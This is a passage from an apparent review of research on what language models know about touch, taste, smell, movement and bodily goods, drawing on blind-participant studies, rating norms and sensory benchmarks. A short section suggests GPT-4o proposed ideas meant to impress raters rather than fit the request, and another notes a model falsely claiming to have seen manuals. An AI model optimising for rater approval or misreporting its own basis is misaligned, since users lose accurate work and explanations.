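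The wording of the question helps to explain the pattern. Speed and colleagues asked participants to rate what "people" experience, because they expected blind participants to answer zero throughout if asked about their own sight. The blind participants' ratings for sight therefore measure what they know about other people's experience. Their ratings for touch were supposed to do the same, but seem to have been influenced by their own experience. A text-only learner's ratings for any sense are like the blind participants' ratings for sight, because they can only describe what other people experience.

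In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) looked for signs that blind people understand verbs of sight partly through their hands. Twenty-five blind and 25 sighted Italian speakers memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar", "to see a guitar" and "to hear a guitar". They learned half of the phrases with their hands resting on a table and half with their hands behind their back. Later they heard each verb and had to recall the object.

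Blind and sighted people both remembered fewer phrases about handling things when their hands were behind their back, perhaps because the posture interferes with imagining the action. Dutriaux and Bottini predicted that blind people would also remember fewer phrases about seeing, because they explore objects with their hands. Instead, blind people remembered these phrases better with their hands behind their back, while posture did not affect sighted people's memory for them. This suggests some connection between the hands and verbs of sight in blind people, but it is poor support for the theory behind the prediction.

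A study of mime gives clearer evidence that people's knowledge reflects their own experience. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for things too large to handle, but just as often for things that people handle. Both groups might mime peeling a banana, for instance, but sighted people were more likely to go on to mime eating it or to trace its shape.

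### What about smell, pain and touch?

Researchers have studied knowledge without experience mostly in blind people, but sight contributes less to most bodily goods than touch, smell, taste or the body's internal senses do. The nearest comparable work on the body concerns people born without hands, and Ostarek and Bottini review several of these experiments. While watching someone else's hand reach for an object, people born without hands looked ahead to where it was going, as other people do. They also understood and remembered hand actions about as well as anyone else, although one study found that their short-term memory for actions was worse.

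So people can learn a lot about reaching and grasping without ever having done either. But unlike a text-only learner, these people had watched other people's hands all their lives and had moved other parts of their own bodies, so they didn't learn it from words alone.

For people who can't feel pain or smell, the most obvious problem is detection. A child born unable to feel pain can learn from her parents that a hot pan burns, but may still leave her hand on the pan because no pain makes her pull it away. A man born without a sense of smell may know that sour milk smells bad and still pour it into his coffee. A text-only learner can't even look at the hand or taste the coffee, so it has to rely on someone's description.

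The experiments on blind people tested what they believed about appearance and what they associated with colours, but not how much they valued sight, such as what they would give up in order to see. A woman who has never felt pain might correctly rank a broken leg as more painful than a paper cut and still be baffled that her friend keeps putting off a filling. She would have misjudged how much a few minutes of pain counts against months of toothache.

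A learner would also need to interpret carefully what people say they are missing. A man blind from birth may have arranged a good life to which sight would add little, while a painter who went blind last year may feel that she has lost nearly everything. Both could be right about their own lives, so averaging their answers would give the learner an estimate that fits neither.

### Can blind people stand in for a text-only learner?

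Hauptman and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They asked 19 people who had been blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but not the other.

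People and the model all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between blind people, sighted people and GPT-4. For individual objects, the agreement was less close:

| Compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Sighted people with a separate sighted group | 0.72 |
| Blind people with the same sighted group | 0.59 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 |
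| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 |

So blind people's answers were closer to sighted people's than GPT-4's were to either group's. GPT-4 also erred in putting tape for scrapbooking 4.75 standard deviations above its own average number of colours, while both groups put it close to their own averages.

Hauptman and colleagues describe the June 2023 version of GPT-4 they used as trained exclusively on text, although GPT-4's training also included images. The model's explanations are also unreliable evidence of how it reached its answers. It justified its estimate for the instruction manual with "Most I've seen", but it has never looked through a manual. Blind participants more often gave reasons, for example that bright colours grab a child's attention.

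Blind people and models typically seem to have opposite weaknesses. Half of the blind participants didn't say that bananas are yellow, but blind participants had good theories about why things have the colours they do. GPT-4 could correctly name the colour of an aardvark or an axolotl, but Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it had a theory behind its answers or had absorbed enough text to imitate one. A model's success on facts about appearance is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same success in a person, who can't memorise a large part of the web. Likewise, blind people's mistakes about polar bears don't show that a model will make the same mistakes.

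Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable at all. He thinks studies of blind people bear on the narrower question of whether understanding words about sight requires sight. They show that it mostly doesn't, so a text-only model's lack of eyes is not by itself a reason to expect it to fail with words like "glimmer" or "yellow".

The conclusion that language alone is enough does not carry over to text-only learners. A blind child learns the word "smooth" while running her hand along a table, and can ask her father whether glass is smooth too. She can use experiences from her other senses to interpret what people say about sight, and people will correct her when she gets it wrong. A text-only learner may have processed more than a thousand times as many words as she will hear in her life, but it has to interpret the words for every sense using only other words.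 No human case is comparable, because a child without any senses could not learn a language.

This difference probably matters most for judging how good or bad an experience is. A blind woman whose friends travel for hours to see a famous view can compare their pleasure to her own at a concert. She may not know what the view is like, but she knows what it is to enjoy something enough to travel that far for it. A text-only learner would have to estimate both pleasures from the record of what other people wrote and did.

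## How well do models know touch, taste, smell and bodily movement?

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how strongly they experience a concept through each sense, or through actions of each part of the body. For example, people might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it. Researchers can ask a language model for the same scores, called sensorimotor ratings, to compare models with people on every sense at once.

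### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words. They took the human ratings from two existing collections:

- The Glasgow Norms contain 829 people's ratings of general qualities. Xu and colleagues used seven: valence, arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), dominance (how much control it makes people feel), size, association with male or female behaviour, concreteness, and how easy the thing is to imagine.
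- The Lancaster Norms contain 3,500 people's ratings for six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception) and for actions of five parts of the body (the legs, the arms, the mouth and throat, the torso, and the rest of the head).

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and they received almost the same instructions as the human raters. When the models' responses included the objection that they had no body, the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing instead of how much "you" do.

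People disagree about these questions, so Xu and colleagues needed a human benchmark. They correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had rated the same words, and correlated the ratings from each run of a model with each person's. They counted a match when there was no good evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. With four models, there were 28 possible matches for the seven general qualities, 24 for the six senses and 20 for the five parts of the body.

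| | All four models | GPT-4 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Every match on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, whose training included images, and none came from GPT-3.5 or PaLM, which Xu and colleagues describe as trained only on language.

Matching the human benchmark is not very hard. Two people's ratings differ partly because each person uses the scale differently. A model that has learned from millions of writers may give something like an average answer, and an average usually agrees with any one person better than a second person does. A model's failure to match the benchmark is therefore more informative than a match.

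Agreement was highest on valence. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reported that average valence ratings from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated with people's at above 0.90. For leg actions, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was much better at judging which words people think of as good than which ones involve the legs. It may not have learned to judge valence from text alone, because its developers also fine-tuned it on human feedback.

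These models are from 2023 and long out of date. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

### A later study of the six senses

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tested GPT models from 2023 and 2024 on 3,611 words from the Lancaster Norms. For the human benchmark, they repeatedly split the raters of each word into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' averages. These are the results for three of the four models:

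| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

When rating words for smell and taste, GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. But people gave the average word only 0.47 out of 5 for smell and 0.38 for taste, so ranking all 3,611 words by taste mostly means ranking things that have no taste, such as poems and nostrils. People's order for those is largely arbitrary, and a model could do well on this test and still be wrong about many foods.

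GPT-3.5's poor result on touch is also hard to interpret. It gave the average word 3.97 out of 5 for touch, while people gave it 1.21. The gap looks more like a misreading of the question than a lack of information about which things people touch.

Lee and colleagues also examined words that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated very differently from people. The models gave the higher rating in 42 of 44 such cases for smell and 31 of 35 for taste. They rated "vineyard" high for smell and moderate for taste, while people thought mainly of how a vineyard looks. When asked to explain, a model mentioned grapes and wine. The models likewise rated "clothier" high for touch, because clothiers handle fabric.

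For some illnesses, however, the models' ratings were too low. People rated "leukaemia" high for interoception, perhaps because it made them think of pain or fear, while the models rated it low. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the definition, since a person can't directly feel that their blood count is abnormal, though someone who has had leukaemia would probably remember the exhaustion.

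### What do these ratings measure?

Asking people how much they experience a flower by smelling it only measures whether smell is involved. "Perfume" and "sewage" should both score high for smell, and "massage" and "slap" should both score high for touch and arm movement. A model could therefore get all eleven sensorimotor ratings right for every English word without any information about what perfume smells like or whether people enjoy massages.

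Valence ratings separate "perfume" from "sewage", but each rating applies to the word as a whole. The rating for "flower" doesn't show how much of the pleasure comes from the scent, the colour, or a friend having brought the flowers to the hospital. It also doesn't show what anyone would give up to have them.

These studies therefore test a fairly small part of what a learner needs to know about a bodily good. Tests of particular senses come closer to measuring knowledge of what things are like.

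### Smell

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations from six providers, without web access, on 1,010 questions in eight categories, written using published data on odours. Many of these models take in images, but none can smell, so they had to rely mainly on what people have written. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 64.4% across the eight categories.

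| Question | Guessing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this molecule have a smell? | 50% | 92% | 92% |
| Which of four words best describes its smell? | 25% | 78% | 80% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Which of two molecules smells more pleasant? | 50% | 74% | 75% |
| Which of 138 words describe its smell? | – | 39% | 42% |
| How similar do two mixtures smell, on a four-point scale? | 25% | 26% | 35% |
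| Which smell receptors does it activate? | – | 51% | 53% |
| Which of four things gives off these chemicals? | 25% | 80% | 80% |

The questions about 138 words and about receptors can have several correct answers, so the score for each gives partial credit:

score = 2 × correct choices / (choices made + correct answers)

If a molecule smells fruity, sweet and green, a model that labels it "fruity", "sweet" and "floral" scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 67%.

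The question about pleasantness is the closest to a question about value. The models chose correctly about three times in four, even though the two molecules in each pair differed by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. When they rated pleasantness on that scale, their ratings correlated with people's at about 0.60, far below the 0.90 for the valence of words. One likely reason is that a word like "perfume" appears in many sentences that show what people think of it, while few people have written about any particular molecule. People also disagree about which smells are pleasant, and the benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

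The models were worst at comparing mixtures. When two mixtures that smell alike shared many molecules, the models were right about 85% of the time, but when they shared few, the models were almost always wrong. They seem to have compared the lists of ingredients, but mixtures with no molecules in common can smell alike. This weakness matters outside the laboratory because the smells of coffee, wet wool and a baby's head all come from mixtures.

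Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the compounds' common names and once with a notation that writes each molecule's structure as a string of characters. Every configuration did better with the names, by about 7 percentage points on average. They conclude that the models mainly recall what people have written about named compounds and do not work out a smell from the molecule's structure. However, the strongest models lost little without the names. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, dropped from 62.0% to 59.6%. It may have identified each compound from its structure and then recalled the same facts.

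### Guessing a scent from a description

Most people who enjoy the smell of coffee don't have the knowledge about chemicals that the benchmark tests. *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether a system could recognise a smell from an ordinary person's description. Forty people sniffed scents from a set of 20 and described them aloud without naming them. The system turned each description into a vector and picked the scent whose catalogue entry had the most similar vector. Participants could refine their description after a wrong guess, and the system had three guesses in total.

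The system identified the scent in 22 of 80 rounds, or 27.5%. Three different random guesses would succeed 15% of the time, so the descriptions helped, but not much. The system identified lemon in all four rounds and never identified rose, jasmine or rosemary.

The system also guessed some scents much more often than others. It guessed peppermint 30 times and never guessed rosemary. In a second task, participants described how one scent differed from another, and 137 of the system's 648 guesses were peppermint. It was right in 87.5% of the rounds where peppermint was the answer, but guessing peppermint so often would raise that score even if the system couldn't tell the scents apart.

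The result may understate what language models know. The system used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and can't reason in words. The catalogue entry for rosemary gave its botanical name and chemical registry number but didn't describe its smell. When one participant described a fresh, green plant that people might put in a stew or on chicken, the system guessed eucalyptus. A chatbot would probably have thought of cooking herbs. The study also doesn't show how often another person could have guessed the scent from the same description, and most people would be unsure given something like "fresh and green".

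### Touch

In a similar experiment from the same laboratory, *TouchAI* (Zhong, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) had 40 people put their hands into a black box containing two of 20 fabrics. The system was given the identity of one fabric and guessed the other, the target, from the person's description of how they differed. It had up to five attempts, and after each wrong guess the person compared the target with the fabric it had guessed.

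The system succeeded in 18 of 80 tasks (22.5%), compared with 23.7% expected from random guessing. Participants rated its wrong guesses 4.8 out of 10 on average for how similar they felt to the right fabric.

The average may hide differences between fabrics. The system identified silk satin every time, but this is weak evidence that it knew anything special about satin, because each fabric was the target only four times. A system guessing at random would have about a 0.3% chance of identifying a given fabric all four times, and about a 6% chance of doing so for at least one of the 20 fabrics.

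The method may explain much of the failure. The system added the vector for the known fabric to twice the vector for the description, then looked for the fabric closest to the sum. If a person described the target as "less scratchy than wool", the embedding of that phrase may well lie close to "scratchy" and "wool", which would pull the guess in the wrong direction. The test suggests that this particular system is unreliable at identifying fabrics from descriptions, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would confuse satin with denim.

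Another possible test is to give a model readings from a touch sensor. On one benchmark reported in *Touch-R1* (2026), GPT-4o scored 35% on hardness and 19% on friction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36% and 21%. A model trained on touch data scored 79% and 61%. The gap mostly shows that GPT-4o and Gemini can't read a type of data they had little or no training on. A person who knows that silk is smooth would also struggle to recognise silk from a sensor's output.

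### Taste

People's enjoyment of food depends heavily on smell, so the smell benchmark is also partly a test of flavour. In its last category, models had to match a list of airborne chemicals to a source, usually a food or drink such as mango, cheese or coffee. Three models got 80% right, though there were only 30 questions. These questions test food chemistry, which people don't need to know to recognise a mango by smell. A model could also identify a mango from its chemicals without being able to predict which foods go well with it.

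Marjieh and colleagues' similarity test measures flavour more directly but covers only ten flavours. Lee and colleagues collected ratings for far more words, and the models' mistakes are more revealing than the correlations. The models rated "saline" high for taste because it is salty. People rated it low, presumably because they think of a hospital drip, which nobody tastes. People rated "wheat" high, probably thinking of bread, while the models rated it low, perhaps because people rarely eat raw wheat. In both cases the models seem to have followed the definition, while people thought of how they usually encounter the thing.

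Models can also exaggerate how much an experience involves taste and smell, and some ways of scoring them conceal this. These are the average ratings for "teatime", on a scale from 0 to 5:

| | Hearing | Taste | Touch | Interoception | Smell | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Lee and colleagues compared such profiles using cosine distance:

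distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists of ratings, and identical lists have a distance of 0. For "teatime" the distance is only 0.032, even though GPT-4o's rating for smell is more than twice people's. The formula compares only the relative sizes of the ratings, so doubling every rating in one list wouldn't change the distance. The distance can therefore be small even if the model greatly overestimates how intense teatime is.

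### Movement

Xu and colleagues conclude that models agree with people least about movement. Their counts give only slight support to a difference between movement and the senses, since 2 of 20 is not much worse than 4 of 24. They also report, for each rating, how far each model's agreement with people fell below people's agreement with each other, in standard deviations. Averaging these gaps gives a different picture:

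| | General qualities | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PaLM | 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

A negative number means the model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other. Relative to the human benchmark, three of the models did worse on the senses than on movement, and GPT-4 did equally well on both. The low correlations for movement may therefore partly reflect disagreement among people, who might reasonably differ about how much they experience a flower with their torso. The gaps are only a rough guide because they also depend on how much the correlations vary between pairs of people.

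The models had trouble with movement, though. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people describe movement less often than other aspects of experience, much as they seldom write that a hug is warm. The other is that concepts of movement depend more on having a body, for which they cite evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder for people to process action words. But GPT-4 has no body either, and its ratings for the arms agreed with people's better than people's agreed with each other. That favours the first explanation, at least for ratings.

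Ratings of this kind also leave out most of what matters about movement. A model that scores "stairs" high for the legs has associated the two, but it may not predict that a man with a bad knee will find going down harder than going up, or that he will stop visiting a friend who lives on the third floor. Questions about such effects would test bodily knowledge better, and people with bad knees could check the answers.

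### Does English have too few words for smells?

Vocabulary is one plausible reason why text teaches some senses better than others. English has many words for colours and shapes that can describe almost anything. It has few words that describe only smells, such as "musty" and "fragrant". People more often name the source, saying that a room smells of coffee or wet dog. Zhong and colleagues note in their study of scents that smell has no standard vocabulary like the one for colour.

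Because of this habit, a text-only learner would learn more about some aspects of smell than others. From "the kitchen smelled of coffee" and the rest of the paragraph, it can learn that coffee has a smell, where people come across it and that they like it. It can't learn which other things smell similar unless somebody writes down the comparison. The results for smell fit this pattern. Models were good at identifying what gives off a set of chemicals and poor at judging whether two mixtures smell alike.

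Makri and colleagues cite research showing that some languages have more abstract words reserved for smells than English does, and that their speakers name smells more efficiently. A model trained on enough text in such a language might learn more about how smells relate to each other. A model trained mostly on English might draw false conclusions about smell from gaps in English vocabulary.

Makri and colleagues compared languages by giving seven models the task with 138 descriptive words in 21 languages. English had the highest average score, followed closely by French, Spanish and Russian, while Korean, Chinese and Swahili were among the lowest. The ranking is poor evidence about the languages' vocabularies because the researchers had another model translate the English list into the other languages, so a language would have gained nothing from having a precise word for the smell of damp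 earth. English probably came first because the list was originally in English and models train on more English text.

Combining answers from different languages helped. Makri and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a word that describes the smell above one that doesn't, where guessing would give 0.5. DeepSeek Reasoner scored 0.78 when they combined its answers in three Germanic languages and 0.83 when they combined all 21 languages. The researchers suggest that the languages contribute complementary knowledge. But averaging more answers usually reduces random errors, even if every answer draws on the same knowledge. Asking the question 21 times in English would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

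A lack of vocabulary is a weaker explanation for touch and movement. English has plenty of words for textures and ways of moving, such as "velvety", "trudge" and "skip". People broadly agree about how common materials feel, as Zhong and colleagues note in the fabric study, even if one person calls cement rough and another calls it very rough. The bigger problem may be that people seldom need to use these words.

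## Do models draw on bodily knowledge when nobody asks for it?

In the rating studies in the previous section, researchers asked models directly how much people experience a word through each sense. Requests for plans and policies rarely include such a question. Suppose a hospital asks a model to cut its catering costs, and the model proposes a central kitchen that delivers sealed trays at half past four. The plan doesn't mention that patients mind eating lukewarm food alone in bed, though the model would probably give that answer and explain why if a nurse asked.

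A human planner gets bodily reminders that a model doesn't. Someone who works on the catering plan through lunch, for example, will get hungry. In an article from UCLA Health, researcher Akila Kadambi describes the body as a built-in safety system that registers when a person is uncertain or depleted.

For a system that drafts plans, using knowledge unprompted matters more than being able to use it when asked, because readers mostly choose among the options in the draft. A model that ranks shared meals first whenever they are on the list might still include them in only one draft out of ten. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* notes that people usually think of their best options first, and reports that models generate options in a different order.

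### What comes to mind?

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, measured what 21 models bring up unprompted. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first experiment, each model received 293 abstract nouns and gave four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. The prompt's example was "sympathy", with one answer from each of the categories that the researchers later used:

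- Sensorimotor: "hug"
- Social: "friends"
- Internal state and emotion: "joy"
- Verbal association: "sun"

Another model sorted the answers into these categories, and sorting some of them by hand barely changed the results. Compared with people in an earlier study, the models gave many more verbal associations and far fewer feelings and other internal states.

The models mentioned sensorimotor properties about as often as people did, but for different words. Suppose 50% of people's answers for "comfort" and 10% for "theory" are sensorimotor. A model with those percentages reversed would have the same average, 30%, but would give more sensorimotor answers for "theory" than for "comfort". Chlapanis and colleagues therefore correlated the models' percentages with people's across all the nouns. The best correlation, averaged over the four categories, was 0.37, while two groups of people would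 correlate at about 0.97.

Translation may explain some of this gap, because the human answers came from a German study and the models worked with English translations. But a second experiment, based on an English study, gave similar results. In that experiment, the models wrote five clues to help a partner guess each word. On 236 abstract words, the models' best correlation was about 0.33 according to the paper's main text and 0.36 according to its appendix, compared with 0.91 for people.

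The human figures set a very high standard, because they compare one group's average with another's. A model that gives much the same list each time is more like one person answering repeatedly. The second experiment had about 30 people per word, so a standard formula gives the expected correlation between two individuals:

ρ = R / (N − (N − 1)R) = 0.91 / (30 − 29 × 0.91) ≈ 0.25

One person's answers would then correlate with the group's at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. The best model still falls short of 0.48, but by much less than it falls short of 0.91.

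Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, because the models did better on 119 concrete words. Even on those words, the best model reached only 0.53, against 0.92 for people. Many bodily goods, such as bread and blankets, are concrete, so the gap may well extend to them.

### The same models, asked directly

Chlapanis and colleagues then had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as touch, emotion and the word's relation to one's own movement. The models agreed with people much more closely:

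| Correlation with people | Listing properties | Rating, all 14 dimensions | Rating, five sensory dimensions | Rating, own movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall score on the ratings. The human ceiling is about 0.89 in the paper's main text but about 0.78 in an appendix. If the appendix figure is right, the best model had practically reached the ceiling.

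Larger models were much better at rating the senses, but not reliably better at rating movement or listing properties. Llama's sensory score rose from −0.16 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion. But Gemma 3 27B had the lowest listing score of all 21 models, below the 0.27 of the 4-billion-parameter version. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more scale and more text probably won't close the gap, which they attribute to training that consists of predicting words from other words.

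That explanation is plausible, but these models were later trained to give helpful answers. A model might list "court" and "law" for "justice" because it has learned that people want informative answers. The experiments don't separate the two causes.

### Features inside the model

To find out whether models store this information internally, Chlapanis and colleagues examined two smaller Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that became active just before the model would produce certain kinds of noun. One sentence described friends who seem to have forgotten a birthday and then jump out of the dark, and it stopped just before the word "surprise".

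For most of the 14 dimensions, the activity of the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these figures somewhat, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.6 across 751 nouns. The features were not very specific, though. One that tracked the sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one that tracked movement responded to forceful or momentous events.

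Chlapanis and colleagues then held one feature at a time at a high value in the smaller model and repeated the listing task. A sensory feature increased sensorimotor answers by 5.3%, and a feature for internal states increased answers about internal states by 9.4%. These features can therefore influence what the model writes, which is some evidence for the causal role that Yetman requires of a representation. But Chlapanis and colleagues regard the test only as a check on what the features do. Turning up a feature for the body could make a model mention the body for "theory" as well as for "comfort", so it wouldn't correct the mismatch.

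### Sensory words in stories

Writing a story is closer to drafting a plan, since the writer decides what to include. *The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) took 1,000 prompts from a Reddit creative writing forum and compared one human story per prompt with stories by 19 models. The human stories all date from 2018 or earlier, so language models are unlikely to have written any of them.

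They scored each story on 12 scales: the six senses and five parts of the body from the Lancaster Norms, plus concreteness. For each scale,

score = (1/n) Σ rating(w) × rarity(w)

Here n is the number of rated words in the story. Rarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for words that occur in fewer stories. A story with many rare smell words would therefore score high for smell.

Every model differed significantly from people on at least 10 of the 12 scales. The Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while most Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o fell in between. Given the same prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash began with a chipped mug warming the narrator's hands, and Phi 4 began with the narrator's childhood knack for noticing peculiarities.

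These differences were small compared with people's average scores, and were statistically significant partly because there were so many stories. The method also ignores context, so "she embraced the new strategy" could count as physical contact. A high score is not necessarily better, since a story with too much sensory detail can read less like a person's work.

Still, some of the 19 models used more sensory language than people did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lacking a body makes models avoid it.

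### Did preference training discourage sensory language?

Hicke and colleagues considered two explanations for why models use too little sensory language. One is that the models never learned to recognise it. They tested this by fitting linear probes to five small models, including BERT and GPT-2, using 272,600 human stories. The probes predicted the stories' scores fairly well for most senses, explaining roughly 30% to 60% of the variation, but never more than 17% for actions of the torso. Each score is an average over a story's words, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which words the story contains. The results therefore show that the models register sensory words, but not that they encode much about the sensations.

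The other explanation is preference training, in which developers train a model towards the replies people prefer. Hicke and colleagues analysed 44,848 pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The rejected replies scored higher on eight of the 12 scales, including sight, touch, smell and arm movement. Most Llama, Phi and Qwen models fell furthest below people on the scales where the rejected replies most outscored the chosen ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between these two gaps was 0.92.

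This is suggestive, but each correlation is based on only 12 points. The Gemini models showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation of −0.75 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sight and concreteness may vary more than the other scales between any two sets of texts, which would produce strong correlations in either direction. Some replies may also have been rejected for describing violence, which involves a lot of physical language. A better test would compare stories from the same model before and after preference training.

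These preferences also would not easily explain the missing feelings in *The Grounding Gap*, because the chosen replies scored slightly higher than the rejected ones for interoception, the scale closest to internal states.

### Passing the time in a room

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking for a plan. They gave 176 people and GPT-4o a list of objects in an imaginary room and asked them for ways to pass the time, each with a goal and a scoring system. In one version, GPT-4o also received a participant's values and thinking style.

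| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Activities for several people, when somebody else was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When GPT-4o was given a person's profile, 74% of its ideas were mental or artistic, and other people rated its ideas as less physically demanding than human ideas. Including the person's values didn't lead the model to suggest more rest or company.

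Lu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the model's lack of a body and of motives of its own. They also suggest that preference training favours ideas that raters find interesting over resting or cleaning. The ratings fit the second explanation, because people found GPT-4o's ideas more novel and slightly more fun than the human ones. The model may have suggested activities that would impress someone, which is slightly different from what it was asked for. If it planned a person's actual week, the plan could still include too many activities like kalimba practice and too little rest.

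There seems to be no published study of which bodily goods models include when asked to describe a good day or a good life. The nearest work measures other things:

- *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores models' answers on seven areas, including health and relationships, but has no separate score for touch, food or movement.
- *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025) evaluates the quality of 43,880 explanations of mental, physical and social well-being.
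- *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) has models discuss what makes a day good, but analyses their grammar.

When Opper, an AI company, asked models how they would spend one day as a human, Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested preparing a meal, taking a walk and talking to people. But a question about becoming human is likely to prompt an answer about the body.

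Researchers could compare a model's description of a good day with records of people's best days. Legally Sociable's blog post *Finding “the perfect day” from American Time Use Survey data* (2025) describes a best day with six hours of family time, two hours with friends, two hours of exercise and an hour of eating and drinking. The post questions whether many people would want all of that in one day, so the comparison should allow for several kinds of good day.

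### Do these tasks reveal what models value?

A model's first associations with a word show which words it produces easily, but they are weak evidence of what it would choose. Likewise, a widow asked for the first things that "marriage" brings to mind might say "ring" and "church", though what she misses is having someone next to her in bed.

When models do choose, they can agree with people surprisingly well. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed people and GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The choices of two people who saw the same pair correlated at 0.22, while GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33, or 0.36 if it reasoned first. The model's correlation was higher partly because its answers were more consistent, but it also chose the life that the majority preferred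 in an estimated 86% to 92% of cases.

The researchers also varied income and lifespan within the stories, so they could calculate how much income a longer life was worth. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, they were 50% to 150% away. The human results were unpublished when the researchers tested the model, so it can't have memorised them.

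This is direct evidence about how much weight GPT-5.4 gives to different parts of a good life, and it counts against inferring distorted values from a list of words. But the experiment didn't vary touch or food. Every story also spelled out what each life contained, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-5.4 would include something like friends in a good life without being prompted.

The wording of a request also affects what a model brings up. Wang and colleagues got a model to describe the ingredients of a rice dish by asking it to imagine seeing the dish. Similarly, a hospital manager who adds "consider what meals are like for the patients" will probably get a plan that mentions cold food and eating alone. This is an easy way to include goods the manager thinks of, but it doesn't help with those that neither the manager nor the model brings up.

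Researchers could test whether a model overlooks shared meals or undervalues them by having it draft the catering plan, then choose between its draft and a version with a shared dining room at the same cost. If it consistently chose the dining room, the omission would come from how it generates options. If it chose its own draft and patients chose the dining room, the model would be giving too little weight to eating together.

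## Do images, sensors and human ratings supply what text leaves out?

Developers can add photographs, sensor recordings, or people's ratings of what they experience to a model's training text. Photographs are by far the most common addition, and researchers disagree about how much they help.

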